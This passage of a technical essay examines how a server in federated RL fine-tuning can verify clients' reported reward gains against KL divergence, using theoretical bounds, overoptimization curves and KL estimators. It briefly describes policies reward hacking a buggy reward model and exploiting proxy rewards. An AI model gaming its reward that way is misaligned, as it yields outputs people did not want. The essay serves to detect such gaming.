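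The right side of the inequality is a convex function of the two rates, so the server can use overall pass rates and still have a valid bound. Rates for individual prompts give a stricter one. Suppose the reference policy's pass rate is 0.39 on half the prompts and 0.01 on the other half, which also averages 0.2. The smallest KL divergence that allows an average of 0.8 comes from raising the first group to 0.99 and the second to 0.61. That divergence averages 1.51 nats per prompt, nearly twice the figure from the overall rates.

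Even so, these thresholds are low. Raising the pass rate from 0.2 to 1 can take as little as ln 5, or 1.61 nats. A client whose true divergence exceeds that can claim any pass rate without failing the check. The forum log discussed earlier shows 0.00055 nats per token, which comes to 1.65 nats over a 3,000-token response. For long mathematical reasoning, then, the check is useful mainly early in training or on prompts that the reference policy almost never solves.

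### The best policy at each divergence

The square-root bound is no looser than it needs to be, because a policy can reach it when rewards are normally distributed. Suppose the reference policy's rewards on a prompt are normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and β is 0.5. The optimal policy multiplies the probability of each response by exp(r/β), which is exp(2r), and rescales. This shifts the mean reward to 2 and leaves the distribution normal with standard deviation 1. The KL divergence between two normal distributions with standard deviation 1 is half the squared distance between their means, which here is 2 nats. The gain in mean reward is also 2, which equals σ√(2 KL).

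In general, the optimal policy in the normal case has a gain of σ²/β and a divergence of σ²/(2β²). Monteiro Paes and colleagues describe the square-root bound as non-achievable, which is true for many reward distributions but not for this one. Their own contribution is an exact formula for the optimal policy π* under any reward distribution:

gain = β × [KL(π* ‖ π_ref) + KL(π_ref ‖ π*)].

The second divergence averages over the reference policy's responses instead of the trained policy's. The formula follows from log(π*/π_ref) = r/β − log Z. Averaging this over the optimal policy's responses gives the first divergence, and averaging it over the reference policy's gives minus the second. Subtracting the second average from the first removes log Z, so the two divergences sum to gain/β. In the normal example both divergences are 2, so the gain is again 0.5 × (2 + 2) = 2.

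Lowering β raises both the gain and the divergence of the optimal policy, tracing a curve of gain against divergence whose slope at each point is the β that produced it. If the slope were steeper than β, a slight increase in divergence would add more reward than penalty, so the policy would not be optimal. In the example, reducing β from 0.5 to 0.4 raises the gain from 2 to 2.5 and the divergence from 2 to 3.125. The average slope between those points is 0.44, between the two coefficients.

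A single run with a fixed β does not follow this curve, but as long as it is improving its objective, its gain must grow by more than β times the growth in its divergence. This gives the server a weak test for gains that are too small for the reported divergence. If a client trains with β = 0.05 and reports a divergence of 10 nats and a gain of 0.2, its penalised reward, which is the objective it is meant to improve, has fallen by 0.3 since the start. No theorem rules that out, but the server should check why it happened.

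Penalised reward also has a ceiling. *RL-finetuning LLMs from on- and off-policy data with a single algorithm* (2025) states that every policy falls short of the optimal penalised reward by exactly β × KL(π ‖ π*). In the normal example, the ceiling is the optimal policy's penalised gain of 2 − 0.5 × 2 = 1. A policy with a penalised gain of 0.6 is 0.4 below the ceiling and therefore 0.8 nats from the optimal policy. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) recommends penalised reward as a measure of training methods for this reason. PPO and GRPO ended up far below the limit in the experiments above, so a GRPO client that reports a value right at the ceiling has either trained unusually well or made up its numbers.

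The server can compute the ceiling at any β, not only the client's. At β = 0.5, a report with a gain of 3 and a divergence of 4 nats has a penalised gain of exactly 1, which equals the ceiling, so it passes. At β = 0.35, the same report has a penalised gain of 1.60 and fails, because the ceiling is 1.43. Taking the strictest result over all β gives the square-root bound again, because λ in the proof is 1/β. Mroueh writes β for this reciprocal, so a client that follows his notation would report a coefficient of 2 where the formulas here have 0.5.

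### Best-of-n sampling

A client can also raise its reward without training, by drawing n responses from the reference policy and keeping the one with the highest score. This is best-of-n sampling. In the experiments of Monteiro Paes and colleagues it came close to the largest possible gain at every divergence. The usual formula for its divergence is

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n,

which gives 0.64 nats for n = 4 and 1.84 nats for n = 16. To derive it, rank all possible responses from worst to best on a scale from 0 to 1. If no single response has appreciable probability and no two scores tie, the rank u of a random response is uniform, and the rank of the best of n has density nuⁿ⁻¹. Averaging the logarithm of that density over the selected responses gives the formula.

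*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) showed that the formula, which many papers had treated as exact, is only an upper bound. In its counterexample, the model has two equally likely outputs, one good and one bad. Best-of-n sampling can at most return the good one every time, so the divergence never exceeds ln 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit as n increases. If no response has a probability above δ, the formula overstates the divergence by at most 2n(n − 1)δ. For n = 16 and a δ of one in a million, that is less than 0.0005 nats.

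This condition usually holds for long responses, but pass/fail rewards violate the other condition because many responses get the same score. With a pass rate of 0.2 and n = 16, choosing at random among the responses that pass raises the pass rate to 0.97. The actual divergence is 1.44 nats, but the formula gives 1.84. A client that reports the formula's value instead of measuring its divergence would overstate it and make the reward check more lenient.

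The formula is still useful to the server as an upper bound. It limits the divergence of best-of-16 sampling to 1.84 nats, so a client that says it uses this method cannot truthfully report 2.5. If σ is 1, the client's gain cannot exceed √(2 × 1.84), or 1.92. For normally distributed rewards, the best of 16 draws averages 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, so the client could exaggerate its gain only slightly without exceeding the bound.

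### What σ measures, and what heavy tails do

It is tempting to use the standard deviation of the reference policy's rewards as σ. For normally distributed rewards this is correct, but Arbel, Marchal and Nguyen (2019), in *On strict sub-Gaussianity, optimal proxy variance and symmetry for bounded random variables*, show that in general σ² is at least the variance and may be larger. For pass/fail rewards the two agree only at a pass rate of one half. At any other rate q, as Atouani, Marchal and Arbel (2025), in *Optimal sub-Gaussian variance proxy for 3-mass distributions*, recount, the smallest valid value is

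σ² = (1 − 2q) / (2 ln[(1 − q)/q]).

At q = 0.2 this is 0.216, while the variance is 0.16. A server that used the variance would require 0.36/(2 × 0.16), or 1.13 nats, for a rise from 0.2 to 0.8. It would then reject an honest client that had made the same rise with 0.9 nats. With the correct value the requirement is 0.83 nats, the same as from the pass/fail formula. (The match is exact because 0.8 and 0.2 are mirror images. For a rise to 0.95 the pass/fail formula requires 1.34 nats and the square-root bound 1.30.)

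Some reward distributions have too many high scores for the sub-Gaussian condition. A milder condition, sub-gamma, adds a scale parameter c and allows the exponential average to grow faster:

log E_ref[exp(λ(r − m))] ≤ λ²σ² / (2(1 − cλ)) for 0 < λ < 1/c.

Mroueh shows that the bound then becomes

gain ≤ σ√(2 KL) + c × KL.

With σ = 1 and c = 0.5, a divergence of 2 nats can account for a gain of 2 + 1 = 3. The report that failed earlier now passes, only because the assumption about rare rewards has changed.

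The check fails completely when the reward has a still heavier tail. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove that if the probability of exceeding a high reward threshold falls more slowly than any exponential, some policy has an arbitrarily high mean reward and a divergence arbitrarily close to zero. Such a policy produces a response with an enormous reward slightly more often.

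A version of this could happen to a truthful client through reward hacking. Suppose a reward model has a bug that gives a certain nonsense string a score of 100,000, all other responses score 0, and the reference policy produces the string once in a million responses. Training raises that to once in ten thousand. The mean reward rises from 0.1 to 10, with a divergence of 0.00036 nats. σ is finite because the rewards have a maximum, but it is about 19,000, while the standard deviation under the reference policy is 100. If the server estimated σ from 10,000 reference responses, it would have a 99% chance of seeing only zeros. It would then calculate that no gain was possible and flag the client's true report as an error.

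Kwa and colleagues tested how likely this is with two actual reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and one with 7 billion. The larger model's scores for 16,000 responses from a chat model were approximately normal. The smaller model's scores for 30,000 sequences of random tokens were also approximately normal, but the larger model's scores for random tokens were harder to classify. The researchers also searched for token sequences that the larger model scored highly. The best one scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33 for the chat model. It was so improbable that using it 1% of the time would add 13.35 nats of KL divergence and raise the average score by about 0.02.

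These results suggest that the square-root bound is reasonable for such models, though a sample of 16,000 gives little information about events rarer than one in 16,000, and the search may have missed better sequences. It is safer for the server to set a fixed range and have clients clip every score to it, because any reward with a range of width b is sub-Gaussian with σ at most b/2, whatever the reward model.

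A server that can sample the reference policy on the right prompts can also estimate the limit directly, without σ. Monteiro Paes and colleagues do this by weighting each sampled response by exp(r/β). The weighted mean reward minus the unweighted mean estimates the optimal policy's gain, and the same weights give that policy's divergence. Repeating the calculation for many values of β traces the largest possible gain at each divergence. Monteiro Paes and colleagues found that about 1,000 responses per prompt were usually enough, and used 10,000 for their main results.

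This takes a lot of compute for a routine check. A Fed-GRPO client processes up to 320 prompts per round, so checking its 2,560 training responses would require 320,000 reference responses. The method also cannot measure large divergences from the reference policy. However small β is, the weights can at most concentrate on one of the n samples, so the estimated divergence never exceeds ln n, or 9.2 nats for 10,000 samples. Near that limit, the estimate depends on the few best responses in the sample and may be too low, which could again make an honest client's report look impossible.

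### When the server does not know the reference rewards

Computing the bound requires the reference policy's reward distribution on the client's prompts. Of the four systems compared earlier, only INTELLECT-2 lets the server measure this distribution itself.

The deviation that Fed-GRPO clients report cannot be used as the reference policy's σ, because it describes the policy in training. Mroueh gives a companion bound that uses the trained policy's σ, but it replaces the divergence with KL(π_ref ‖ π), which clients do not normally compute. A client could report its reference rewards before training starts, but the server could not verify those either.

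The server might instead measure σ on public prompts with the same reward model. The conclusion then depends on how closely those prompts match the client's, so a failed check is evidence of a problem but no longer proof. If σ is 1 on the public prompts but 1.5 on the client's, a gain of 3 needs only 2 nats, and the report that looked impossible could be true.

If the server knows only that rewards lie between 0 and some maximum R, it can use the version of the bound in Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2025), *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*:

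gain ≤ R√(KL/2).

For pass/fail rewards, the range-only bound implies that a rise of 0.6 in the pass rate needs at least 0.72 nats, whatever the starting rate. Applying the exact pass/fail formula to every possible starting rate raises this minimum only to 0.79 nats. At 2 nats or more, the range-only bound allows a gain of 1, the largest possible with pass/fail rewards, so it rules out nothing.

The server can check even less when a learned reward model has no fixed range. A client that multiplied all its scores by ten would report ten times the gain at the same divergence, and the server would have no grounds to reject the report without an independent value for σ.

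The server can still solve the bound for σ to find how widely the reference rewards would have to vary for the report to be true. The smallest possible σ is gain/√(2 KL). A gain of 3 at 2 nats requires a σ of at least 1.5. If public prompts give a σ of 1, a somewhat unusual set of prompts could explain the difference. The same gain at 0.02 nats requires a σ of at least 15, so the client would need either a very different scale of scores or a rare response with an enormous reward. The server can request to see either one.

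## Can measured overoptimization curves serve as a standard for client reports?

The theoretical bound lets a client exaggerate its reward considerably, because real training gains much less reward than the bound allows at a given KL divergence. A server could set a tighter standard by measuring how reward grew with KL divergence in earlier trusted runs. Researchers have drawn such curves since 2022 to study overoptimization, in which the proxy reward keeps rising while the gold reward, the quality the proxy stands for, stalls or falls.

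### Gold reward against divergence

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the first systematic measurements in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Paying people to judge enough responses would have cost too much, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, marking the higher-scoring response in each pair as preferred. They trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90% of the labels and kept the rest for testing. They then optimised a policy against each proxy, using best-of-n sampling or PPO, and recorded the proxy and gold scores as the policy moved away from its starting point.

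Write d for √KL, and count reward from the reference policy's mean. The formulas they settled on for gold reward are

best-of-n sampling: gold gain = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gold gain = d(α − β log d).

Each method has its own α and β. This β is a fitted coefficient that sets how quickly the returns diminish, not the KL penalty coefficient, which was zero in most of these runs. With invented values of α = 0.6 and β = 0.2 for reinforcement learning, the gold gain is 0.92 at 4 nats and 1.29 at 16. It peaks at 1.48 where log d = α/β − 1, at about 55 nats, and falls to 1.40 by 100 nats.

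Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats. They then ran the experiment up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats, and the formula predicted the new results well. The evidence is weaker for the reinforcement learning formula, which matters more for most clients. Gao and colleagues fitted that formula to the low-divergence part of each run and checked its predictions against the rest, but they had already seen whole runs when they chose it.

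### Proxy reward against divergence

These formulas describe gold reward, but clients report proxy reward. Gao and colleagues also tried to model the proxy scores but found no satisfactory fit. For best-of-n sampling, a straight line in d looked right but fitted poorly because the scores curve slightly. For both methods, the formulas that worked for gold reward underestimated proxy reward at high divergence, where it seemed to grow roughly in proportion to d. So a server can't use a published formula to calculate the reward a client should have reported from its KL divergence.

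*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) had already reported this roughly straight line. It plotted proxy reward against √KL for policies from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, and the lines were roughly parallel when all the policies trained against the same reward model. The paper explains that, for a small change in the policy, the reward changes in proportion to the change and the KL divergence in proportion to its square, so the reward gain is proportional to √KL. It also expresses the hope that such regularities might help detect unexpected behaviour during training, which is close to the server's task of checking client reports.

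It also suggested that the line might be an upper limit on reward at each KL divergence. A server shouldn't rely on that, because a client with a better training method could honestly report rewards above a line the server measured with a worse one.

The gap between proxy and gold reward has at least two causes. Suppose first that the proxy equals the gold reward plus independent noise, both normally distributed. Selecting responses for a high proxy score then selects partly for lucky noise, and the expected gold gain is

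proxy gain × Var(gold) / [Var(gold) + Var(noise)].

With equal variances, half of any proxy gain is real. Under this model the gold reward would never fall, but in the experiments it did. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to responses unlike those the reward model was trained on. For instance, a reward model may learn that longer answers are better and keep rewarding length after extra length stops helping.

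Optimising an imperfect proxy does not always make the gold reward rise and then fall. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a proxy that is always too high by the same amount still ranks every response correctly, so optimising it does no harm. Other kinds of error can make the gold reward fall from the start, or fall and then recover. The rise and fall can also occur with proxies other than learned reward models. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), a model was trained on medical questions against rubrics, which are lists of grading criteria. On a separate set of questions, its gold score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the proxy score kept rising to 72%. A client that reported only the proxy score would have seemed to improve throughout.

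### What moves the curves

A curve measured on trusted runs is a useful standard only if those runs resemble the client's. The optimisation method makes the largest difference. Gao and colleagues found that PPO needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n sampling for the same gain. If a server calibrated its curve with best-of-n sampling to avoid training, honest PPO clients would appear to gain too little reward for their divergence. The two methods look more alike when gold reward is plotted against proxy reward instead of KL. A server that measures gold reward could therefore also compare it directly with the reported proxy gain.

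The curve also depends on the reward model. A larger reward model lowers the fitted β, so the gold reward starts to fall at a higher KL divergence, while α hardly changes under reinforcement learning. More training data also helps, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the reward models barely beat chance. Policy size mattered less, although the comparison covers only two sizes. The policy with 6 billion parameters started with a higher gold reward than the one with 1.2 billion and gained less, but both peaked at nearly the same divergence.

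A KL penalty raises the proxy reward at a given divergence, but Gao and colleagues found no matching improvement in gold reward, so the penalty widened the gap between the two. In *Over Optimization*, a chapter of his textbook, Lambert instead states that a higher penalty reduces overoptimization at a given KL distance. He cites no experiment, while Gao and colleagues measured the effect but warned that it may depend heavily on other training settings. The safest course for the server is to use the clients' penalty in its trusted runs, since a client with a larger penalty could otherwise appear to be inflating its reward.

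Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) repeated the setup in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, using open models and wrong labels on 25% of the comparisons. They found that combining five reward models conservatively, for example by taking their lowest score, reduced overoptimization under PPO, and that adding a small KL penalty eliminated it. A curve for a single reward model would therefore be the wrong standard for clients that use an ensemble.

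Their horizontal axis isn't comparable with other work either, because it estimates KL divergence as half the average squared log-ratio. This estimate is close to the true value only when the log-ratios are small. Suppose the log-ratio of a whole response is normally distributed and the true divergence is 10 nats. The log-ratio's variance must then be 20, and the estimator, applied to whole responses, gives (10² + 20)/2 = 60. A client that honestly reported this estimate would appear far off a curve plotted against the true divergence.

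Curves also go out of date when developers retrain the reward model on fresh comparisons, as many do while the policy improves. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four such rounds and found that overoptimization tended to shrink from one to the next, though it never vanished. A server that kept using its first curve would predict too little gold reward for later clients and might flag their improvement as suspicious.

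### Small divergences

The reinforcement learning formula fails near the reference policy. Its slope with respect to d, α − β − β log d, goes to infinity as d approaches zero. That contradicts the theoretical bound, which limits the gain to √2 σ times d. Gao and colleagues knew about the problem and tried replacing log d with log(1 + d), which gives a finite slope, but that version extrapolated substantially worse.

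In a federated system this region matters, because a client may take only a few training steps before it reports. Choi, Nam and Lee (2026), in *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, offer a formula designed for it. In the present notation,

gold gain ≈ Ad + Bd².

The coefficient A equals √2 times the standard deviation of the gold reward times its correlation with the proxy. The curve's initial slope is therefore the steepest that the bound allows, multiplied by the correlation. The second term is a correction, usually negative when the gain begins to level off. The server can estimate both coefficients before training from responses that have both proxy scores and human ratings.

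Suppose the correlation is 0.5 and the gold reward has a standard deviation of 1. At 0.01 nats, where d is 0.1, the first term gives a gain of 0.071. The logarithmic formula with the coefficients invented earlier gives 0.106, about 50% more.

Choi and colleagues estimated the coefficients on 30% of the items in several sets of human ratings and predicted the gain on the rest. For a set of rated summaries, the average error at 0.10 nats was 0.017, against an average gain of 0.215. In these tests, they only gave more weight to high-scoring texts in a fixed collection. When they trained a three-billion-parameter model with DPO, using a second reward model as the gold standard, the model achieved about half the gain of that ideal reweighting at the same divergence. Their range also ends at 0.10 nats, below the roughly 0.19 nats of best-of-2 sampling.

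### Clients that train on preference pairs

DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, but it overoptimizes too. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained models of three sizes to summarise Reddit posts. They used DPO and two related methods, each with seven settings of the KL penalty coefficient. GPT-4 judged how often the model's summary beat a human-written one. As the KL divergence from the reference policy grew, this win rate rose and then fell. Runs with a weak KL penalty often did best after training on a quarter of the data and got worse from there.

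Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning formula fitted these win rates with half the error of a quadratic in KL. A quadratic in √KL, which is essentially the best-of-n formula, fitted about as well. The data support using √KL as the horizontal axis, but they don't show which of these two formulas to plot.

The most natural thing for a DPO client to report is its loss, but Rafailov and colleagues found no strong relationship between training loss and win rate. Among models of the same size, the share of preference pairs ranked correctly was no better at predicting win rate. A server is therefore unlikely to be able to calibrate a curve that predicts quality from a DPO client's loss. It would have to measure quality and KL divergence itself.

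### How much divergence the preference data can support

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, add the number of comparisons, M, to the picture. In their model, gold rewards are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, and the gold gain grows roughly as the square root of whichever is smaller, log M or KL. More precisely,

gold gain ≤ σ√(2 × min[KL, log(1 + 2pM)]),

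where p is the share of responses in the data that are relevant to a given prompt. The KL part is the theoretical bound again. The other part holds because M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, and the policy has learned nothing about any others. At best it can pick the top response among the relevant ones, and the best of N normal draws averages no more than σ√(2 log N) above the mean.

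With 100,000 comparisons and p = 1, the two parts are equal at 12.2 nats. Past that point, more divergence cannot raise the limit on the gold gain. With p = 0.01, the two parts are equal at 7.6 nats, but nobody knows p in practice.

In the experiments, a 70-billion-parameter reward model labelled between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters trained on them. For each proxy, Aouad and colleagues found the amount of optimisation that gave the highest gold reward, then fitted that peak against M. The square root of log M explained 97% to 99% of the variation with noise-free labels, and 95% to 96% when about a third of the labels had random errors.

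These figures are less decisive than they look because each fit has two free coefficients and, in the main experiment, ten data points. For the smallest proxy, plain log M fitted almost as well as the square root, at 99.0% against 99.2%. The square root fitted better for the larger proxies when the labels were noise-free. More importantly for the server, the fits test how the peak depends on M, not how reward depends on KL. Aouad and colleagues trained no policies but selected or reweighted responses from the reference policy, which uses divergence much more efficiently than PPO. A server therefore shouldn't treat log M as the point at which a PPO client has overoptimized.

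Doubling the data from 100,000 to 200,000 comparisons raises √log M by only 3%, so a modest addition of similar data probably won't move the peak much. The server should still check a few trusted runs before keeping its old curve.

### A worked example

A server could train eight policies itself, with the same reward model, PPO settings and KL penalty as its clients. At chosen KL divergences in each run, the server would score the policy on its own prompts with a larger reward model to get the gold reward. Wolf and colleagues process their results in much the same way. They group the measurements from eight runs by KL and plot the mean and standard deviation of gold reward in each group.

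The following values are invented. The gold column uses the formula with α = 0.6 and β = 0.2, and the proxy column shows the average of the trusted runs. The last column gives the theoretical limit on the proxy gain if σ is 1.

| KL (nats) | Gold gain | Proxy gain | Limit on proxy gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.92 | 1.1 | 2.83 |
| 16 | 1.29 | 2.0 | 5.66 |
| 36 | 1.45 | 2.9 | 8.49 |
| 100 | 1.40 | 4.7 | 14.14 |

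Runs with identical settings still differ by chance, so the server needs a band around each value. If the results of n runs are roughly normal with standard deviation s, a 95% prediction band for one further run is

mean ± t × s × √(1 + 1/n).

For eight runs, t is 2.36. If the gold gain at 16 nats has a standard deviation of 0.08 between runs, its band is 1.29 ± 0.20. If the proxy gain has a standard deviation of 0.12, its band is 2.0 ± 0.3. With four runs, t rises to 3.18 and the gold band widens to 1.29 ± 0.28.

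Client A reports a divergence of 16 nats and a proxy gain of 2.1. Using its own prompts, the server scores A's model and measures a gold gain of 1.20. Both gains are inside their bands, so neither is a reason to doubt the report.

Client B reports the same two numbers, but the server measures a gold gain of only 0.80, well outside the band. On the fitted curve, the gold gain is 0.80 at about 2.5 nats and again, on the way down, at about 240 nats. B may have barely trained and invented its progress, or it may have trained far too long and understated its divergence. The server can distinguish these cases by measuring the divergence of B's model on the server's own prompts. If the divergence is about 16 nats, as B reported, neither explanation holds. B's model may then have learned something from its private prompts that the server's prompts don't test, or it may have found a flaw in the reward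 model that the trusted runs missed.

The proxy band also limits how much a client can exaggerate its reward. A client that truly gained 2.0 at 16 nats could claim 3.5 and stay well below the theoretical limit of 5.66, but that claim would fall outside the band. The band cuts the most the client could exaggerate from 3.66 to 0.3. The check works only if rewards on the client's private prompts grow as they do on the server's.

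The figure of 240 nats is also doubtful because it lies far beyond the trusted runs. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) fitted two formulas to the scores of training runs as a function of computing power. Both matched the data used for fitting, but their predictions beyond it differed, and the better predictor varied from run to run. A server should only judge reports whose KL divergence falls within the range its own runs cover.

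It also has to measure the spread between runs in its own setting. Coste and colleagues saw so little variation between PPO runs that they used a single run for most of their plots. In *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025), final reward did not rise steadily with divergence across runs with different KL penalties, which the paper attributes to training noise. A band based on the first setting would produce many false alarms in the second.

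### When the curve is worth measuring

The server needs access to each client's responses or individual model, which secure aggregation would hide. It also needs a gold reward that applies to all clients. Fed-GRPO suits this well if all clients train on mathematics, because the server can keep a private set of problems with known answers. FedRLHF and APPA suit it badly because their clients may legitimately want different things from the model.

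For tasks without definite answers, the gold reward is also a proxy, though a better one. One practical substitute is to split the preference data in half and train a separate reward model on each half. Clients train against one model, and the server keeps the other for evaluation. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* used such a split and found that the two scores agreed early in training, then diverged as the policy exploited the first model. The method misses any flaw that both models share.

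If the server only needs to judge the quality of a client's model, the gold measurement is enough. The curve helps when the server must also decide whether to believe the client's numbers, for instance because they determine the client's weight in the average. A gold gain of 0.80 is unremarkable by itself and becomes suspicious only when compared with a reported KL divergence of 16 nats. A truthful client at 100 nats could match the curve perfectly even though its model is past its peak gold reward, so the server should trust that client's report but not necessarily use its update.

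## How large a discrepancy can honest measurement produce?

An honest client whose true reward gain and KL divergence sit exactly on the square-root bound would still fail the check about half the time, because it measures both on a finite sample of responses. The server therefore needs a tolerance, and it has to know how the client measured to set one. Mean reward is an ordinary average, but KL divergence is harder to set a tolerance for because clients can estimate it in several ways, each with different errors.

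### Three estimators

An exact KL divergence would need one term for every possible response. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ responses of just ten tokens, so clients estimate the divergence from a sample of responses.

The plain estimator, the average log-ratio over sampled responses, is unbiased: its expected value is the true divergence. But a single log-ratio is negative whenever the reference policy finds a response more probable than the trained policy does. If the log-ratios are roughly normal, their variance is twice the divergence, so the average over n independent responses has a standard error of

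√(2 KL / n).

With 64 responses, the standard error of the KL estimate is 0.35 nats when the true divergence is 4 nats. Early in training, when the true divergence might be 0.005 nats, the standard error is 0.0125 nats, so an honest client would get a negative estimate about a third of the time.

The never-negative estimator in the GRPO loss, q − ln q − 1, comes from Schulman's *Approximating KL Divergence* (2020). It is also unbiased, because q, the ratio of reference to current probability, averages 1 over the policy's own samples. Schulman tested it on pairs of normal distributions. At a true divergence of 0.005, the standard deviation of a single estimate is 20 times the true value for the plain estimator and 1.42 times for the never-negative one. Most of that advantage disappears at a true divergence of 0.5, where the standard deviations are 2 and 1.7 times the true value.

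At larger divergences, Schulman's estimator is noisier than the plain one. If the log-ratios are normal, its variance is exp(2 KL) − 1 − 2 KL, which reproduces his figures and exceeds the plain estimator's variance above about 0.63 nats. At 4 nats, the standard deviations are 55 for Schulman's estimator and 2.8 for the plain one. It therefore matters a great deal whether a client applies Schulman's estimator to whole responses or to single tokens, where divergences are tiny. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual practice of applying it to each token and summing, which is also unbiased. For example, suppose a response has 400 tokens with 0.005 nats each, or 2 nats in all. If the tokens vary independently, the plain estimate has a standard deviation of 2.0, and the token-by-token version of Schulman's has one of 0.14. The benefit shrinks if most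 of the change falls on a few tokens.

Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025), in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, proposed a third method, the Rao–Blackwellized estimator. At each position, both models give a probability to every possible next token, so the client can compute the exact divergence for that step and then add up these values along the sampled response. The estimate is unbiased and never negative, and its only remaining randomness comes from which response the policy sampled.

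They compared the estimators on a GPT-2 model that they had trained with DPO to write positive film reviews, using 512 prompts and 4,000 responses to each. The table gives the average estimate in nats and its standard deviation, after averaging over the prompts.

| Estimator | 1 response per prompt | 10 responses per prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 6.76 ± 0.16 | 6.76 ± 0.05 |
| Schulman's, on whole responses | 6.28 ± 2.54 | 6.28 ± 0.79 |
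| Rao–Blackwellized | 6.76 ± 0.11 | 6.76 ± 0.03 |

A standard deviation of 0.16 nats for the average of 512 responses corresponds to about 3.6 nats for a single response. The normal formula predicts √(2 × 6.76), or 3.7, so it works well here. The Rao–Blackwellized estimator reaches the same precision with roughly half as many responses.

Schulman's estimator gives values that are too low on whole responses, which Amini and colleagues attribute to numerical instability. Rare responses that the reference policy strongly favours could also contribute, because they account for much of the average of q. If a sample misses them, Schulman's estimate can be up to 1 nat below the plain one.

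The Rao–Blackwellized estimator can have a higher variance than the plain one, although Amini and colleagues also state that it never does. Suppose the trained policy writes "aX" and "bX" half the time each, while the reference policy writes each 20% of the time and "aY" the other 60%. Every sampled response then has a log-ratio of ln 2.5, so the plain estimate is always exactly the true KL divergence, about 0.92. The Rao–Blackwellized estimate is 1.61 for "aX" and 0.22 for "bX". The server should request a measured standard error rather than assume a small one from the method's name.

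The estimator can also affect training. Shah and colleagues show that if a client puts the plain estimator directly into the loss, its gradient averages to zero, so the penalty adds noise but has no average effect. An honest client with a large β could then drift far from the reference policy, and its penalised reward could fall.

### When sampling and training software disagree

Many clients generate responses with one program, built for speed, and train with another. Both load the same weights, but they add numbers in different orders, so rounding gives the same token slightly different probabilities. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) gives an example from a model solving a competition problem. The two programs produced similar probabilities for most of one sentence. But after "The problem states", the generating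 program produced "that", while the training program gave the highest probability to a colon and a line break.

In *How Much Training-Inference Mismatch Can On-Policy Distillation Tolerate?*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured this gap at 0.0008 nats per token for a seven-billion-parameter model on vLLM, a widely used generating program. In *End-to-End MXFP8 Reinforcement Learning on Blackwell*, Zhang (2026) found about 0.0007 for another model in ordinary 16-bit arithmetic. The gap was about 0.0017 for a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its parts, and 0.007 to 0.009 in most set-ups that used 8-bit arithmetic.

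These gaps add up along a response. At 0.0008 nats per token, a response of 2,000 tokens accumulates 1.6 nats. This is the divergence between the policy as the generating program runs it, π_gen, and the policy as the training program runs it, π. It does not mean that the client's divergence from the reference policy is wrong by 1.6 nats. With the plain estimator, the client averages log π − log π_ref over responses from π_gen, and the expected result is

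measured KL = KL(π_gen ‖ π_ref) − KL(π_gen ‖ π).

Before the first update, π equals π_ref, so the two terms cancel and the client measures exactly zero, however large the mismatch. If a client instead takes the policy's probabilities from the generating program and the reference policy's from the training program, the second term is missing, and the client would report 1.6 nats before any training.

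Later in training the error can be smaller or larger than 1.6 nats. Suppose each policy is a normal distribution with standard deviation 1 in many dimensions, and training moves it 3 units, giving a KL divergence of 4.5 nats. A mismatch of 1.6 nats moves π_gen a further 1.79 units. The client still measures 4.5 nats if that shift is at right angles to the direction of training, but it measures 9.9 if the shift is in the same direction and −0.9 if it is in the opposite direction. A shift at right angles seems the most likely, because there is little reason to expect rounding errors to line up with what training changed. The published gaps don't show which case occurs, because they compare the two programs with each other and not with a reference policy.

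The reward check should use KL(π_gen ‖ π_ref), because π_gen wrote the responses that were rewarded. By the formula above, this divergence equals the measured value plus the mismatch, so the server can add the mismatch before testing, provided that the generating program doesn't noticeably change the reference policy's own mean reward. This correction works only for the plain estimator. The documentation of PyTorch's *k3_kl_token_estimate* warns that, when tokens come from any source other than the policy being measured, Schulman's formula stays non-negative but no longer estimates either KL divergence.

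An average mismatch can also hide rare, large disagreements. *Rethinking Training–Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found small, bounded differences between the training and inference programs in a dense model. In a mixture-of-experts model, a few differences were extreme, largely because the two programs sent the same token to different experts. A standard error that assumes normally distributed log-ratios could then be much too small.

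A mismatch between the training and inference programs can even make the reward collapse in an honest run. In an experiment in *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference*, a mixture-of-experts model's training reward fell from 0.57 to 0.26 after step 280, while an otherwise identical run with no mismatch reached 0.75. In a separate GRPO experiment, the estimated divergence between successive policies looked normal while the reward was already falling. A client that reports a sudden drop in reward alongside a normal divergence may therefore be honest.

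### Conventions that create false contradictions

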